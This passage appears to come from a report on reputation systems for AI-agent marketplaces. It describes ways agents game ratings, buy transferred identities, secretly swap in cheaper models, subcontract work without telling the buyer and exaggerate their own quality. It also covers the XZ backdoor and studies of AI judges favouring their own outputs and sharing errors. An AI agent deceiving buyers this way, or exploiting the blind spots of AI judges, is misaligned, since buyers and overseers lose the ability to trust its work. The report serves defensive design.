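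A rate limit on note-taking tasks can't stop an attacker who needs only one such task. Lowering β doesn't help either, because it cancels out too. Xia and Wang also tried setting the weights from the measured correlation between skills, but this failed because the correlation was real. Checking the attacker's record would reveal no lies, because the attacker really had done the note-taking.

Requiring direct evidence was the defence that worked. If an agent has never attempted a phone task, its other results don't count towards its phone score. This brought regret back to zero and kept the benefit of separate scores for honest agents.

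An attacker can get round the rule by attempting one phone task and failing. With 64 perfect note-taking tasks, its score is then 6.4 / 7.4, or about 0.86, which was enough to win phone work again. A second failure lowers the score to 0.76, which wasn't enough. Xia and Wang stopped at 64 note-taking tasks, but by their formula 128 would bring the score back to 0.86. They consider this a steep cost, but it might not be for an agent that can take notes automatically, because even at a cent per task, 128 tasks cost $1.28.

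The attacker could also score 1.0 more quickly by hiring a competent agent for a single phone task and submitting the result as its own.

The underlying fault is that the formula ignores how much evidence is behind an average. A standard statistical correction would help, though Xia and Wang didn't test it. Suppose every agent starts with an imaginary record of two tasks in each skill, with an average result of 0.5. One success at note-taking then gives a phone score of 0.52, and 24 successes give 0.77. A rate limit would now have some effect, and one bought phone task would bring the score to only 0.67.

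### Selling an identity or changing its model

An attacker can buy a good record instead of earning one. In the ERC-8004 registry, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. According to QuickNode (2026), this type of token was chosen mainly because it can be transferred, and an agent's ratings move with the token to the new owner. Xiong and colleagues explain that a transfer clears the agent's linked payment wallet. This protects payments but leaves the old ratings in place.

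The best time for an honest owner to sell a record is just before quitting, when it is worth nothing to the owner but could be worth a lot to a thief. In the earlier market example without time decay, two years of good ratings let Mallory cheat 81 buyers before the rest stopped paying in advance. At $50 a buyer, a thief who bought such a record would make $4,050.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* would make identities impossible to transfer. That would stop an honest firm from selling a working business along with its name, but a dishonest owner could still hand over the private key. Another proposal, ERC-8181, would have the agent own itself. Ethernal's *What does it mean to sell an AI agent* considers what would happen then if a competitor offered $50,000 for the agent. Nobody could sell it, but its operators could pass control to the competitor's people, and its address, ratings and job history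 would stay the same. Anyone who checked the blockchain would see the change of operators.

An owner can also keep an agent's identity and replace the language model behind it. Suppose a translation agent charges $1 per job and spends 40 cents on a strong model. Switching to a weak model that costs 4 cents raises the profit from 60 cents to 96, and the old ratings keep attracting business until enough customers complain.

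A developer raised this problem in the Ethereum forum thread on ERC-8004, pointing out that an agent's signed identity doesn't include its model. Another participant replied that validators could check the model for services where it mattered, and that relying on reputation was fine for the rest. But after an agent changes models, its reputation still includes ratings that customers gave the old one. The registry for validators' verdicts also hadn't launched when Xiong and colleagues looked for it.

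### Passing the work to someone else

A trusted agent can win a job and, without telling the buyer, pass it to an agent the buyer would not have hired. The spies in EigenTrust gave cheats good ratings, but an agent that subcontracts to a cheat in this way delivers the cheat's work as its own.

The certificate authority CNNIC, for example, gave MCS the power to sign certificates, and MCS misused it. The makers of Chrome and Firefox held CNNIC itself responsible. This gave other authorities a reason to be careful about whom they gave that power, which punishing only MCS would not have done.

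Suppose Alice pays Ben $100 for a security review, and Ben pays Mallory $40 to do it, but she does it badly. If only Mallory's score falls, Ben has made $60 and can hire another cheap agent next time. Lowering only Ben's score gives him a reason to check the work, but Mallory can go on doing bad reviews for other contractors. A sensible rule would make each agent fully accountable to whoever hired it. Ben would refund Alice's $100 and lose reputation with her, then claim his $40 back from Mallory and rate her himself. Alice wouldn't need to know that Mallory existed.

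Blaming whoever did the work can also be unfair. In one experimental set-up in *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), a main agent receives a task and may pass all or part of it to a subordinate. The subordinate sees only the main agent's instruction, which may omit sensitive context or reword the purpose. An honest subordinate could therefore help with something harmful without being able to tell.

*The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) proposed records that would help settle such disputes. Each result would carry a list of the agents that handled it and a note of who or what had checked it. Each task could come with a contract stating the goal, the budget, the deadline and how many times agents may pass the work on. If an agent uses 8,200 tokens (the units of text that models process) when the contract allows 6,000, the buyer's software can reject the result but keep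 the output for inspection.

These contracts are easy to evade. Agents report their own token use, and those that don't understand a contract ignore it. Prakash's software records the limit on passing work along but doesn't enforce it. The proposal doesn't assign liability, so even if the list shows that Mallory did the review, it doesn't determine whether Ben owes Alice a refund.

Prakash's experiments concern a related problem, agents that exaggerate their own quality. In a simulation with ten agents, three of which exaggerated, choosing the agent with the highest claimed quality gave an average result of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality. Relying on claims was worse than choosing at random in only 10 of 36 other set-ups, so the result depends on how much the agents lie.

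A test with real models, on only ten tasks, gave weaker results. The dishonest agent was Claude Haiku, which was instructed to answer in one or two sentences and claimed the highest quality. Always choosing it scored 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for choosing at random. Always choosing the best model, Claude Sonnet, also scored 9.30, so choosing by verified quality did no better than chance. The judge, which Prakash describes as independent, was also Claude Sonnet, so it was marking its own answers and those of a closely related model.

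### The XZ Utils backdoor

Requiring direct evidence and forbidding subcontractors wouldn't have stopped the attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a first patch in October 2021, then did two years of mostly useful work. In 2022, other accounts complained that the volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow and urged him to accept help. Many people who have studied the case suspect that the person or group behind Jia Tan also ran those accounts. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and gained the power to publish new versions.

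In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through the program that administrators use to log in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the cause and announced it on 29 March, before the backdoor had reached most stable releases of Linux.

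Jia Tan's record was recent, and it came from the same project and the same kind of work as the betrayal. Jia Tan also needed to succeed only once, whereas an on-off attacker has to rebuild its score after each fraud.

A betrayal like this is profitable when the gain is larger than the honest income it destroys. Suppose an agent makes a profit of $100 a month and expects to stay in business for two years. Its good name is worth about $2,400, so stealing a $200 payment would be foolish, but stealing $5,000 would be profitable. Maintaining XZ was volunteer work, while secret access to many servers could be worth millions, so no reputation earned in that job could have been valuable enough to keep such an attacker honest.

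AI could reduce the work needed to earn trust before an attack. The XZ attack seems to have taken years of skilled work on one project. A group with capable coding agents could run helpful accounts on hundreds of projects at once and betray whichever became most valuable.

### Do AI raters favour their own kind?

To catch bad work before it does harm, someone has to judge it, and in a market of AI agents the judge will often be another AI. Tomašev and colleagues suggest AI judges for contracts whose results ordinary software can't assess, but these judges may be biased toward work by models like themselves.

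In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favored their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names reduced the effect slightly, so the models were probably responding to features of the text such as style. Doctors hadn't finished rating the answers, so the study can't establish whose ranking was closest to the truth.

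The preference can extend to related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no judge rated its own output, but judges from four families of open models still gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. The judges found text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for this removed 61% of the measured effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves.

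Objective criteria don't fully stop AI judges from favoring their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, which the researchers could check by running the tests. Most judges were more likely to pass failing code if they had written it. In a separate test of instruction following, using a panel of five judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

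Other studies found mixed results. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of about equal quality and found that eight of 20 models favoured their own, nine favoured other models' and three were close to neutral. The study used two AI judges to decide which answers were equal, so any preferences they shared could have affected the results. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT judges favoured models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges didn't. A check in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong preference of this kind.

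Whether a market collects rankings or marks may explain some of the disagreement. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than other judges did, yet gave them lower marks than those judges did. Of the eight models in that study, four gave their own answers higher marks than the other judges did, two gave about the same and two gave lower ones. Registries such as ERC-8004 collect marks instead of rankings, so models' bias toward their own answers could be smaller there, or reversed for some models.

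Where the bias does exist and most buyers' agents use one model, a seller can benefit without colluding with anyone by building its service on that model. Style can help in other ways. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank about 1.3 places better, though longer answers may sometimes actually be better.

### Ten raters, three witnesses

Raters without favourites can still make the same mistakes. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide roughly as much information as

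n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

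Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that better models can share more of their errors. They asked judges which of two answers was better and compared several panels:

| Panel | Judges | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli's panel | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
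| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Adding the small models made the panel more independent but not necessarily more accurate. The three leading models reached the right majority verdict 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the panel of 11. So a buyer shouldn't replace good judges with bad ones for variety, but also shouldn't treat agreement among good judges as close to proof.

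Agents that run on the same model are likely to be even less independent. When Hossain and colleagues added a second copy of a small model, trained in the same way but from a different random starting point, the panel gained the equivalent of only 0.11 judges. If 100 agents' errors have a correlation of 0.5, their ratings are worth about two independent opinions. Checking that every agent has a different owner wouldn't reveal this correlation, and maximum flow would still count the agents' separate trust edges.

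The correlation matters less for plain facts. If 100 agents each paid for a file and 60 didn't receive it, those are 60 separate pieces of evidence, whatever model the agents use. But if all 100 received a fluent translation with the same subtle error, they might all miss it. A seller who finds one kind of bad work that a popular model doesn't detect could collect honest five-star ratings from every agent that uses that model.

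### Remedies and their costs

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity include its operator, model or software version, permitted tasks and past behaviour. A buyer could then see whether an agent's ratings were earned by an older version. The owner would have to prove which model was running, perhaps by letting a validator repeat some of the work. Even then, new instructions can change an agent's conduct without changing its model.

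Resetting an agent's record with each new version would be hard on honest agents, since developers replace models every few months. A market could carry over part of the old record, but Xia and Wang attacked this kind of borrowing. If old results have a weight of 0.1 and the new version has no results yet, the 0.1 cancels out of the average and the new version inherits the whole score. To prevent this, the new version would need some results of its own first, or a cautious starting score.

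Liability along a chain of agents requires someone at each step who can pay. Tomašev and colleagues would extend their rule about verified owners to agents that other agents create, and add tamper-proof logs to trace harm to the decision that caused it. These measures would make it harder for Ben to disappear after the bad security review, but they would help less if Ben's owner were a company with no money.

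Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, so that the money is already available to take if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. A contributor to the Ethereum thread argued that for most uses, deposits aren't secure enough without a way to verify work and settle disputes. Mao and colleagues describe a system on the Virtuals platform that holds the buyer's payment until an "evaluator agent" approves the work, and warn that attackers could compromise the evaluator. Using three evaluators might add little protection if they all tend to miss the same problems.

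Deposits also have to be large enough and held for long enough. The agent with a $2,400 reputation would still profit from stealing $5,000 unless it had put down at least $2,600, which many honest newcomers couldn't afford. A flaw like the XZ backdoor might also be discovered years after the agent got its deposit back, and the damage could exceed any deposit.

Limiting what a good score allows an agent to do works even when nobody can tell an honest agent's record from a patient attacker's. For example, a buyer could refuse to pay any agent more than $50 in advance, however good its score. But an agent with 100 customers could still take $5,000 in a day, so the limit has to cover all customers together. AgentValve sets this kind of limit, but it also blocks many honest payments.

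For harm that isn't mainly financial, the limit can apply to access. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, which determines the data it can read and the actions it can take. A software project could let a highly rated agent write code but have someone else build and publish each release. This might have exposed the XZ attack, because part of the backdoor was in the published package but missing from the public source code. It would also slow honest contributors, and if the releases were handled by another agent running on the same model, that agent might miss the same flaw.
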